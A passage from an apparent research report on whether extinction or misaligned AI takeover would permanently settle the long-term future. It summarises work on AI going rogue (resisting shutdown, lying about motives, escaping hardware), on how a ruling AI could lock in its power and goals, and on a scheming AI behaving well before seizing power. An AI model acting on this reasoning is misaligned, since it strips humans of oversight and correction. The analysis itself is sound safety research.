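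Estimates of whether there will be expanding civilisations in the part of the universe that humanity could affect depend heavily on how one reasons from one's own existence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* compares the self-indication assumption with the self-sampling assumption, which MacAskill used to argue that the present is unlikely to be the hinge of history. Under self-indication, one should be almost certain that there will be many such civilisations. Under self-sampling, one should be about 85 per cent confident that there will be none, unless one is sure that planets of long-lived stars can support advanced life. A figure near 50 per cent is a compromise between these assumptions and doesn't reflect much knowledge about aliens.

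The table combines these chances with the earlier ones for another species on Earth. If replacements are as good as humans, preventing extinction keeps a fraction of its value equal to the chance that the region would otherwise stay empty.

| Another species evolves technology | Aliens come if none does | Region stays empty | Value kept if replacements are half as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 63% |
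| 16% | 15% | 71% | 86% |
| 16% | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 0% (no life survives) | 50% | 50% | 75% |

All of this assumes that a technological civilisation would go on to use the region, which it may not. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) finds that the self-indication assumption gives pessimistic odds that a civilisation like ours survives to expand. But these odds would not change the 75 per cent figure if they applied equally to humans and their successors on Earth. If each would expand with probability s, and aliens might take whatever was left, preventing extinction raises the chance that somebody uses the region by s(1 − r)(1 − a). Without replacements, the increase would be s. A lower s reduces both increases by the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change.

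### Would a replacement be as good?

MacAskill gets 75 per cent by treating the replacements as equally good in expectation. He offers this as the natural position for someone who thinks nobody can predict how good a distant civilisation will be. He suspects that most readers will expect aliens and other species to do worse. But those readers are then judging which civilisations would be better, so they can no longer say that extinction is special because it only requires the judgement that some civilisation is better than none.

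How much worse a replacement for humanity would be depends on why one expects humans to do well. In its *better futures* series, Forethought distinguishes three possibilities. Even in good conditions, beings with different starting preferences might hardly ever come to agree about what is valuable; humans might come to agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs; or all three might largely agree. Only the second gives a strong reason to prefer humans as such, and Forethought finds it less plausible than the others. If the best futures are a small fraction of the possible ones, the preferences that humans happen to share are unlikely to lead them all to aim for those futures. Anything that did lead them all there, such as unusually good arguments for the correct moral view, should work on aliens too.

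I find this persuasive against a large and confident preference for humans, but it doesn't establish equality. Aliens who reached this region would come from civilisations that kept expanding, so they would not be a random sample of intelligent beings. Hanson and colleagues argue that selection favours behaviour that promotes colonisation, largely regardless of motive. Such a civilisation might care little about anyone's welfare, or might not be sentient. Another mammal species would at least start with a nervous system much like ours.

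### What extinction leaves open

Extinction settles the human future completely. In the earlier two-outcome example, where every bad transition was worth 0, the transition settled 97 per cent of the long-run variance. Suppose instead that every bad transition kills all humans but spares other mammals, that MacAskill's chances are both 50 per cent, and that a replacement has the same average value and spread as a human success. The bad outcome is then worth 0.675 on average, and the transition settles only about 15 per cent of the variance.

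That overstates how open the future would be. Much of the remaining doubt is about whether alien civilisations are on their way, and in Hanson and colleagues' model many have already set out. Lock-in is defined by the probabilities of a well-informed observer, who would know how common such civilisations are and might be nearly certain whether one would come. But even that observer could be unsure whether another mammal would ever develop technology, because that could still be a matter of chance.

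Whether human extinction is permanent also depends on what caused it. A virus that infected only humans would leave other mammals alive. But humans live on every continent and can store food and build shelters, so an impact or a war that killed all of them would probably kill a great many other species. Forethought concedes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If only simpler life survived, evolution would have to repeat more steps to produce intelligent life before the Earth became too hot.

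If AI causes the extinction, which is the case the either-way argument is mostly about, neither route may be available. Forethought thinks that an AI civilisation that outlived humanity would plausibly keep aliens out. Other mammals would have little chance of building a civilisation on a planet the AI was already using, even if it left them alive. The exceptions are cases where the AI does not last, or where people use AI to make the virus and no AI system can carry on without them. Otherwise the AI would already occupy the region, and what remained open would depend on whether its rule and aims could change.

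## Would rule by misaligned AI be permanent?

An extinct species cannot bring itself back, but rulers can lose power or change their aims. Arguing that AI takeover would be permanent therefore requires showing that an AI in control of the world could and would keep both its power and its aims for as long as civilisation lasts.

### What counts as a takeover

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its motives or escaping from the computers it is meant to run on. He calls it a loss of control if so many AIs go rogue, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans "sidelined, or dead". He prefers this term to "AI takeover", which suggests a single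 coordinated plot. Many AIs could go rogue separately, keep competing and trading with one another, and still end up with all the power between them. Humans came to dominate other animals in much the same way, without any group having planned it. The broader definition of AI takeover includes both coordinated and uncoordinated cases.

Carlsmith's definition of losing control covers cases ranging from an AI with almost no power that escapes from a sealed laboratory to AIs that already run the companies, courts and armies and then stop obeying. It excludes cases where people hand over control knowingly, without deception or threats, however badly things turn out. It therefore leaves out a slow and lawful loss of human influence. It also leaves out an AI general that conquers a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders, but the case would count if the general then refused to give the army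 back.

After a takeover, the AIs might kill everyone, they might let people live without any power, or people might keep a small share of the world's resources. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an AI needs only a little kindness towards existing beings to let humanity survive, whatever it does with the rest of the universe. "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, is ambiguous because it covers both human extinction and outcomes where humanity survives but loses almost everything else it might have had.

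How bad it would be for humans to keep only a small share of resources depends on how value increases with resources. If humans held one in every million stars in the Milky Way, they would still have at least 100,000. That might be nearly as good as having everything if value has a low ceiling, but if value is proportional to resources, humans would have lost 99.9999 per cent of the possible value, unless the AIs did something worthwhile with the rest.

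### How a ruler could keep its power and its goals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, makes the fullest case that anyone could rule for that long. It argues that once AGI exists, it will be feasible to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

To do so, the institution needs a lasting record of its values. Writing is a poor way to keep one, since nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. An AI could instead store a whole mind, which could judge cases nobody had foreseen. Digital storage also makes errors easy to correct. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between checks. If the system keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about three in a million, and with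 five copies it is about one in a hundred million. A machine can protect its computations in the same way, by performing each step several times on separate hardware and passing on the most common answer. For a computation of *w* operations, this takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations.

Those figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies of its software, and of whatever it needed to rebuild, all over the world. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy it. Ord puts the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century. An AI civilisation should be safer, because it would not catch diseases and could use nuclear power to survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption.

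A perfect record of the original values does not guarantee that the AIs in charge will go on acting on them. To be any use in the world, an AI has to learn, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning might change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution starts up the original version of the AI, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for its judgement.
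- Since the answer might depend on how someone presents the facts, it starts many copies, briefs them differently and has them discuss the matter.
- It resets the AIs that do everyday work as often as it can. Where a job takes long experience, AIs that have learned less supervise the ones that have learned more.
- If some copies drift at random, a majority vote among copies with slightly different histories overrules them.

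MacAskill compares this to Americans being able to call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Voting only removes random drift. It wouldn't preserve the original goal if some discovery would lead every copy to give it up. The institution's last resort would be to avoid making the discovery. It could train simple AIs to recognise dangerous arguments and stop those arguments from reaching anyone else, or it could stop doing philosophy, or halt technological progress altogether. Values that the AIs would abandon if they reflected on them can last a long time if none of them does. But a civilisation that stopped developing too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

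Rivals are another possible threat to permanent rule. The argument assumes an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. Such an institution could make as many loyal AIs as it needed to run its army, factories and administration, so it would not have to fear a strike or a mutiny. It could even assign an AI to watch every human being, but that would probably be excessive, because it would only need to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or leaving for unoccupied parts of space. Cybersecurity is the least certain part of the argument, since a highly centralised world might have weaknesses that a decentralised one does not.

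Human regimes have lacked most of these advantages. Hitler's thousand-year Reich ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and a world ruler would have no foreign enemies. Immortality may matter less than expected. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. But the economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If Sandberg is right, immortality alone would not keep a ruler in power for very long, and the argument depends almost entirely on dominance and loyal subordinates.

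Such rule could still end if it met a stronger alien civilisation, and usable energy will eventually run out. Leaving aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could last that long even if it stagnated completely. They regard the steps about storage and dominance as solid, but are less certain that AIs could be made loyal and kept so.

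A regime could also last without being secure from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can count on staying in office for ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". To see how much this could matter, suppose the regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before.

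| | Chance of lasting over a million years | Chance of lasting over a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% risk every ten years | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5% risk per period, each period twice as long | 42% | 25% |
| The same, but the risk also halves each period | 90% | 90% |

A regime that never improves on its first success will eventually fall, but one that keeps learning how to protect itself might last almost indefinitely. The table can't show whether that regime would still have the same aims.

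### From a designed institution to a misaligned AI

These arguments concern institutions that somebody set up on purpose, and they apply equally to a liberal constitution and a tyranny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expressly leave aside whether institutions could be stable after an AI takeover. Their arguments about storage and dominance carry over, because a backup can preserve any AI's goals. Their argument about loyalty may not, because it assumes that somebody has learned how to give an AI a chosen goal. A misaligned AI exists because its makers had not learned how to do this, and the AI may not know how either.

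The law professor Peter Salib (2024) develops this idea in detail in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, and a post called *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* presents it more briefly. Both are about whether an AI would make itself more intelligent, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that already rules. When Salib writes that an AI fears or wants something, he means only that it will act as if it did. An AI that builds a more powerful AI has the same problem with its creation that humans have with theirs. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI begins to dismantle the hardware that the old one runs on, and when the old one tries to switch it off, the new AI destroys the old one.

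Giving the new AI the same goal might not help. If the first AI's goal counts only the paper clips that it makes itself, a second AI with a copy of that goal will count only its own, so the first will have built a stronger competitor. Even exact copies could conflict in this way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the same worry about emulated human brains, since each copy might care most about its own happiness. An AI could avoid the problem if its goal were about the state of the world and didn't refer to itself, but an AI that got its goals by accident may not have such a goal.

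Salib thinks that what an AI does will depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the danger might accidentally replace itself with a system that had different goals. One that had already solved alignment could improve itself safely. He expects AIs of roughly human ability to recognise the danger without being able to remove it. If the choice is theirs, he expects them to stop improving themselves until they can.

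Once an AI has taken over, this caution makes its goals *more* likely to last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that human-level AI is enough for lock-in, so a ruling AI would not need successors smarter than itself. It could run faster, or in more copies, without becoming a different kind of mind. With no serious rivals left, it could also have those copies work on alignment for a thousand years before it changed anything. In *truepath's shortform*, the forum user truepath suspects that keeping one's goals while expanding one's own abilities is much easier than giving them to a new kind of intelligence. Salib mostly disagrees, and thinks the difficulties remain even for an AI that rewrites its own code. But an AI with no rivals could wait to find out who is right before rewriting itself.

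The greater danger to the AI's goals comes earlier, while it still has to compete. To win, it might have to improve itself quickly, and the version that won might not share its goals. Salib replies that AIs could agree not to improve, and he cites work in game theory suggesting that they would find such cooperation easier than humans do. They would also have to stop human developers from building better AIs, which may be hard to do without taking over first. So the AI that begins a takeover may not be the one that completes it, and another may soon replace the one that does. Humans would not be in charge at any point in this sequence, but which AI's goals prevailed would not be settled until it ended.

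*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) warns that an AI's goals may change when it replaces itself with a more powerful successor. It also says that an AI's values will by default be permanently locked in, because any change would look bad by the values it already has. These claims are compatible if an AI will nearly always *try* to keep its goals but will sometimes fail. It is much easier to argue that an AI will try to keep its goals than that it will rarely fail.

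A misaligned AI also may not have definite goals to keep. The safeguards against drift rely on deferring to the judgement of an original version of the AI. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, one sign of drift is that copies reach different verdicts depending on the order in which they hear the same arguments. An AI whose aims were a jumble of habits from training might fail that test as soon as it took power, and there would then be no fact about which copy was faithful. It could still freeze its aims by refusing to think any further, but it would need a reason to do so. An AI that had learned a great deal since its takeover might also refuse to let its original version overrule it, just as few adults would let a copy of themselves at 18 overrule them.

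Not every AI has reason to want a fixed order, either. The usual argument that it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. An AI that wants something for the distant future is more likely to get it if it keeps its power and its present goals. But this argument is much less convincing for an AI that cares only about finishing its current task, and Carlsmith's messy loss of control could involve many AIs like that. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?*, an online discussion of runaway self-improvement ("foom"), includes another possible exception, AIs that simply value becoming more capable. Their successors could have different goals, and almost everything else about the future could vary, as long as the successors did not wreck their surroundings so badly that progress had to stop.

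Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Under AI rule, unstable regimes would follow one another until one found a way to stay in power. At 1 per cent a year, this would take a century on average, which is short on the timescales that matter to longtermists. This is a good reason to expect that the future would eventually be settled under AI rule, but not to think that the takeover itself would settle it, because the regime that finally lasted might have very different aims from the one that took over.

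If several AIs with different aims took over, none of them could forbid the others to improve, and the argument from dominance would no longer apply. Growiec and Prettner doubt that a balance between them would last. They expect small differences to grow until one AI is in control, because software is easy to copy and an AI can put much of its ability into improving itself. They add that humans would do badly even if the balance held. MacAskill gives two reasons why it might hold. Defence could be much easier than attack, especially between star systems, in which case each power could keep what it had at the start. Powers that could inspect each other's AIs could also sign treaties and have AIs enforce them. In either case the first division of resources would largely determine later shares, and a small human share might last as long as the others. If attack stayed easy, the AIs would go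 on competing, and nobody could say at the time of the takeover whose aims would prevail.

None of this gives humans much hope of ruling again. Growiec and Prettner treat AI takeover as irreversible because the abilities of AIs would grow so much faster than those of humans. If a ruling AI's goals drifted, or another AI overthrew it, an AI would still hold power, and humans would benefit only if its new aims happened to include giving that power back. But Growiec and Prettner also describe an exception, in which an AI that ran everything stopped working. It might rewrite itself to receive unlimited reward for doing nothing, which researchers call wireheading, or it might expect the future to be bad on balance and switch itself off. People would then be surrounded by machines they could neither understand nor operate, and would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive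 level and amid violent conflict. They might not survive, but if they did, their long-run future would again be undecided. The escape-velocity argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the ruling AI keeps trying to rule.

### What a takeover leaves undecided

Even if humans never ruled again, the future could still be worth a great deal or nothing. In a footnote to her paper on existential catastrophe, Greaves considers a non-sentient AI that takes over and drives humanity extinct. She says this need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Such beings would have to exist throughout the long future, but the ruler need not be one of them.

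Some writers have gone further and welcomed artificial successors. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a philosophical commentary, traces this view to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. It also discusses a more cautious version by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, who see AI successors as a fallback in case humanity met with catastrophe anyway. Their proposal is about successors that people would choose and design, so the values of a misaligned AI that seized power need a separate argument.

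Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, compares a misaligned AI with a person or small group using AI to seize the world. Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and that ordinary life still does. Developers can watch an AI far more closely than anyone watches a person, and they try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson found the AI models of the time kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he expects future AIs to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

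But an AI that has taken over is less likely than a typical AI to have good values, because something in its training must have gone badly wrong. Davidson's conclusion depends on which part of the training failed. He distinguishes between training an AI to accept human control and training it to have good values. A takeover is strong evidence that the first kind of training failed, but in his view only moderate evidence that the second did, since an AI might seize power because it cares about human welfare. If 70 per cent of powerful AIs had good values, and those with bad values were twice as likely to take over, 54 per cent of the AIs that took over would have good values. If those with bad values were ten times as likely to take over, the figure would be 19 per cent.

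People who seize absolute power are also unusually likely to be narcissistic or ruthless, and some are vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes. He worries most that developers will train future AIs mostly on automated tasks, which reward drives such as making steady progress and keeping code tidy. AIs with those drives might waste large parts of the future. Overall, he leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Carlsmith likewise grants that a rogue AI's values could be better than those of some human dictators.

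Even if a future ruled by misaligned AI were better than one chosen by a sadistic dictator, it could still be worth very little compared with what humanity might have achieved. Davidson also infers the values of AIs that seize power from the behavior of AIs that haven't, and an AI planning to seize power would have every reason to behave well beforehand. His argument makes it hard to be confident that the future after a takeover would be worth nothing, but it gives much less support to any particular higher estimate.

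A takeover might not immediately decide whether humans survive. In several of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, people live comfortably under AI rule for a while and then die out. For example, the AI's idea of human consumption might omit something essential, such as fresh water or oxygen. This does no harm until the AI discovers how to produce everything else without it and stops providing it. Or the AI might put some value on a product that is lethal to humans, such as a new addictive drug, but start making it only when the economy is large enough. In these cases the AI could have seemed well aligned at the start. Growiec and Prettner also count it as takeover when people give up control voluntarily, so some of their cases are not losses of control in Carlsmith's sense.

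If *p*₃ is the chance that the ruling AI is misaligned from the outset, and *p*₄ the chance that an AI which starts out well aligned cannot correct its goals later, they put the probability of doom after a takeover at

*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

Illustrative values of 30 and 50 per cent give a total of 65 per cent, more than half of it from AIs that began well.

In another scenario the danger builds up gradually. Growth has side effects, such as pollution or the psychological harm of living without any purpose, and the AI's values were fixed before anyone understood them. Growiec and Prettner write the chance that humanity survives until time *t* as

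M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds),

where *m* is the risk of extinction at each moment. In the more conservative version of their model, *m* rises with the logarithm of consumption, so if consumption grows at a steady rate, the risk goes up by the same amount every year. Suppose that the annual risk starts at zero and rises by a thousandth of a percentage point each year. Humanity would then have a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving the first thousand years.

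The future of the people living through that first century would already be settled, though they might well think it was open. On the day of the takeover, a well-informed observer who knew the AI's goals could forecast the loss of oxygen, if the necessary technology was sure to come. In the case of mounting side effects, the observer would not know the date of extinction but could be almost certain that it would happen within a few thousand years. Delay leaves the outcome open only if something could still change it, for example if the AI might revise its goals or break down while people were still able to live without it.

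The same goes for the value of the whole future. In the earlier two-outcome example, where a bad transition was always worth 0, the transition settled 97 per cent of the long-run variance. Suppose now that every bad transition is an AI takeover, and that the future under AI has a 25 per cent chance of being worth 0.8 and is otherwise worth 0. If the ruling AI's aims are still unsettled after the takeover, even the observer can't tell which future will follow, and the transition settles only 69 per cent of the variance. If its aims are permanently fixed by then, the observer can tell, and the figure returns to 97 per cent, although the chances of each future are the same in both cases. Getting the higher figure requires assuming that an AI whose makers failed to control its goals has definite goals when it takes power and will keep them.

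## Are bad outcomes more lasting than good ones?

The either-way premise requires success to be as permanent as failure. One reason to think it would be is that the same methods could protect either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument that institutions could be made stable applies to a liberal constitution as well as to a tyranny. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists developments that could make outcomes last, including people who never die, the settlement of space and institutions that AGI enforces, and none of these is useful only to bad rulers. But if the argument for lasting institutions fails, it fails for good and bad ones alike. In *Weak point in most important century*, Karnofsky calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", though his argument for the most important century relies on it.

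On another view, bad outcomes last longer. Extinction lasts without any effort to maintain it, whereas a civilisation lasts only if it survives every war, plague and dangerous invention. Or perhaps neither kind of outcome lasts, since regimes fall and values drift. Hanson suggests in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that competition might select the same "fittest" values everywhere. If so, the world could end up in much the same condition however the transition went.

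### A model with two states

These views differ over two numbers. Suppose that in any century the world is in either a good state or a bad one. A good state turns bad with probability *l* (for loss) per century, and a bad state turns good with probability *e* (for escape). If at least one of these is above zero, the chance that things are good after *n* centuries is

e/(e + l) + (1 − e − l)ⁿ × l/(e + l) after a good start, and

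e/(e + l) − (1 − e − l)ⁿ × e/(e + l) after a bad one.

As *n* grows, both approach e/(e + l). The gap between them, (1 − e − l)ⁿ, measures how much the starting point still matters.

| Loss per century | Escape per century | Good after 100 centuries, from a good start | Good after 100 centuries, from a bad start | Good in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% or 0%, depending on the start |
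| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 39% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 43% | 50% |

If the chance per century of escaping a bad state (*e*) and the chance of losing a good one (*l*) are both zero, the transition settles the long-run future. If only bad states are permanent, good ones are gradually lost. At a 1 per cent risk per century, only about one in 23,000 good starts is still good after 1,000 centuries. If good and bad states can both change, the start gradually stops mattering, at a rate that depends on *e* + *l*. Over all time, a good start yields on average 1/(*e* + *l*) more good centuries than a bad one. That is 100 centuries if *l* is 1 per cent and bad states are permanent, but 50 if *e* is also 1 per cent.

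One general reason to expect *e* to be smaller than *l* is that a good outcome may need many things to go right at once. If so, most changes to a good world will make it worse, and few changes to a bad world will make it good. If something occasionally replaced the world's arrangements at random, and 5 per cent of the possible arrangements were good, then in the long run the world would be good 5 per cent of the time, however it started. But people don't change their institutions at random. They try to keep good ones and escape bad ones. Their efforts help more against a human tyrant than against a misaligned AI, which may leave nobody able to resist. After extinction, only another species or aliens could bring about a good outcome.

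Someone might also think that extinction lasts but that the effects of every other attempt to shape the far future eventually fade. Forethought points out that this view doesn't justify some usual longtermist priorities, such as preventing AI takeover. If an AI that took over would build its own civilisation, the takeover changes who is in charge and what they value, and the sceptic expects those changes to fade.

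Premise 4 says that success is permanent, and the model also shows how close to permanent it must be for the transition to settle most of the variance in the future's value. Suppose that a bad transition has a probability of 40 per cent and is permanent, and that the future's value is the number of good centuries in it. If *l* is 1 per cent, a good start leads to 100 good centuries on average. The standard deviation is almost as large, because nobody can tell when the loss will come, so the transition settles only about 29 per cent of the variance. Lowering *l* at first barely changes this share, because the average and the standard deviation grow together. The share rises only when *l* is so low that a good civilisation would probably last until some outer limit, such as the end of the Earth's habitable life. If that limit is a billion years away, the transition settles 55 per cent of the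 variance when *l* is one in 10 million per century, and 92 per cent when it is one in 100 million.

### Events that cancel the start

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses nearly the same idea to ask whether people today can do more good by helping the far future than by helping the present. He considers attempts to put the world into a lasting better state. Such an attempt has lasting effects only if the better state persists and the worse state the world would otherwise have been in would also have persisted. He calls the second condition "complement persistence". If the world would soon have recovered from a disaster anyway, preventing the disaster achieves little in the long run, however durable the good state is.

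Tarsney represents failures of persistence as "exogenous nullifying events". A negative event, such as a war that destroys civilisation, puts the world into the worse state whatever state it was in before. A positive event, such as the arrival of a new civilisation after humans have died out, puts it into the better state. After either kind of event, what people did beforehand no longer affects which state the world is in. If the two kinds together happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is exp(−*rt*). His *r* therefore corresponds to the sum of the loss and escape rates in the two-state model.

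Tarsney works out how low *r* has to be by comparing two ways to spend a million dollars. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes the deliberately cautious assumption that work on preventing existential catastrophe would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. If humanity later settles the stars at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star, preventing catastrophe does more good than public health as long as *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century. If humanity stays on Earth, *r* has to be below roughly one in a million per century.

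He is fairly confident that *r* is below one in 100 per year, but he can't rule out values so small that they would make no difference over 100 trillion years. If he gives even a little credence to very low values, expected value favours the far future, though he worries about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

Two of his other conclusions bear on the AI transition. First, *r* differs between features of the future. He suggests that changes to institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, and easier for somebody else to achieve later, so their effects probably fade faster. If so, the transition could settle whether anyone survives but not what the survivors care about. Second, even a fairly low *r* limits how far ahead the effects reach. If *r* is one event per 100,000 years, 99 per cent of the value of preventing a catastrophe comes within about a million years,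 far less than the billions of years in Karnofsky's version of the argument.

### How much one survival is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad has worked out what happens if survival always has to be won again. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century is worth the same amount *v*, every existential catastrophe is an extinction, and the risk is a constant *r* per century. In the terms used above, *l* is equal to *r* and *e* is zero. The expected value of the future is

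v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself. The product is *fv*, whatever the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing this century's risk altogether is therefore never worth more than one extra century. Even cutting the risk of *every* century by 10 per cent, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

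These figures rise if the value of a century grows over time, but they also depend even more on risk being low. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad considers value that grows with the cube of time, as it might while a civilisation spreads through space in all directions. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 60*v* if the risk is 20 per cent, and about 75 million *v* if it is 0.2 per cent.

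He thinks that people who believe the present risk is high, and who also think it enormously important to reduce it, should hope for a time of perils. Suppose that the risk is *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then falls to a lower level *r*ₗ. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ.

The first part is the gain during the perilous period and is never more than *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. With a present risk of 20 per cent, a cut of one tenth has these values:

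| Perilous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the perilous period has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. If the period lasts 50 centuries, the chance of getting through it is about one in 70,000, so what comes after it hardly matters.

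These models are about the value of reducing risk, but they also apply to how long a good outcome would last. If a good AI transition were followed by a 1 per cent risk per century, the good outcome would last about 10,000 years on average, roughly as long as people have farmed. That would be very valuable, but it would not settle the long-run future.

Long-term survival requires a much lower risk per century than people tend to assume, because risk accumulates. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, discusses Bostrom's claim that if humanity might live on Earth for another billion years, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this reduction sounds small only because it refers to the total risk over the billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance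 of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. Common estimates for the present century are around 100,000 times higher.

All these calculations treat catastrophes as permanent. If the world can recover from some of them, the future is worth more than the models imply, but a good transition makes less difference to its value.

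### Could the risk become that low?

Ord calls the condition in which a good outcome lasts "existential security". Aird (2020), in *What is existential security?*, quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The risk need not be zero, but Aird explains that it must either keep falling or be extremely low and roughly stable, because even a small steady risk makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually.

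*Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that even if the risk keeps falling, it has to fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever. If the risk starts at 20 per cent a century and halves every century, that chance is 65 per cent. If it instead falls to a half of its first value in the second century, a third in the third, and so on, it still approaches zero, but the chance of surviving forever is zero and the chance of lasting a billion years is about 3 per cent.

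*Survival Strategies* finds that rapid improvement in the odds of survival is feasible with many independent copies, if the survival of any one counts as success. If ten independent settlements each have a 1 per cent risk of failing per century, and the survivors always rebuild the ones that fail, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in 10²⁰. A single system has a harder task, because it has to keep improving its odds by understanding its surroundings better and be very careful about how it changes itself.

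Independence is hard to get, though. If something has a one in a million chance per century of destroying all ten settlements at once, adding settlements won't bring the total risk below one in a million. An aggressive AI could be a danger of this kind, and more settlements would mean more places where somebody might build one. A world that relied on one AI to prevent this would again depend on a single system.

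*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons for expecting the risk to fall. The first is that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and doubts that the changes people have in mind are large enough. For example, if humanity united, each country would care about everyone instead of only its own people. But China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so preventing extinction would become less than seven times as important to them as it is now. The risk has to fall by a much larger factor than that.

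Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is better. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Under some conditions, this drives the risk towards zero quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. The argument also assumes that the world will spend the right amount on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave that spending to others.

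Settling space is the third reason. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up a tiny part of the one-in-six existential risk that Ord estimates for the next century. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Ord argues that natural risks must be low because humanity has already survived about 2,000 centuries of them. If the risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. This record is very little evidence about the risk from AI or engineered diseases. Thorstad also doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI that had conquered the Earth.

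A footnote in *High risk, low reward* sets aside the idea that AI itself might end the time of perils. This is the paper's most important omission for this report, because on the either-way view a successful AI transition is what makes the world safe. Premise 4 could therefore still be true even if Thorstad is right about wisdom, wealth and space.

### Could aligned AI remove the other risks?

*Duration of the time of perils*, a forum wiki entry by Pablo, lists seven reasons Carl Shulman gave for expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. Several are about physical protection, such as cheap ways to detect and kill germs, and local production that could restart after a disaster. Two are about AI: aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

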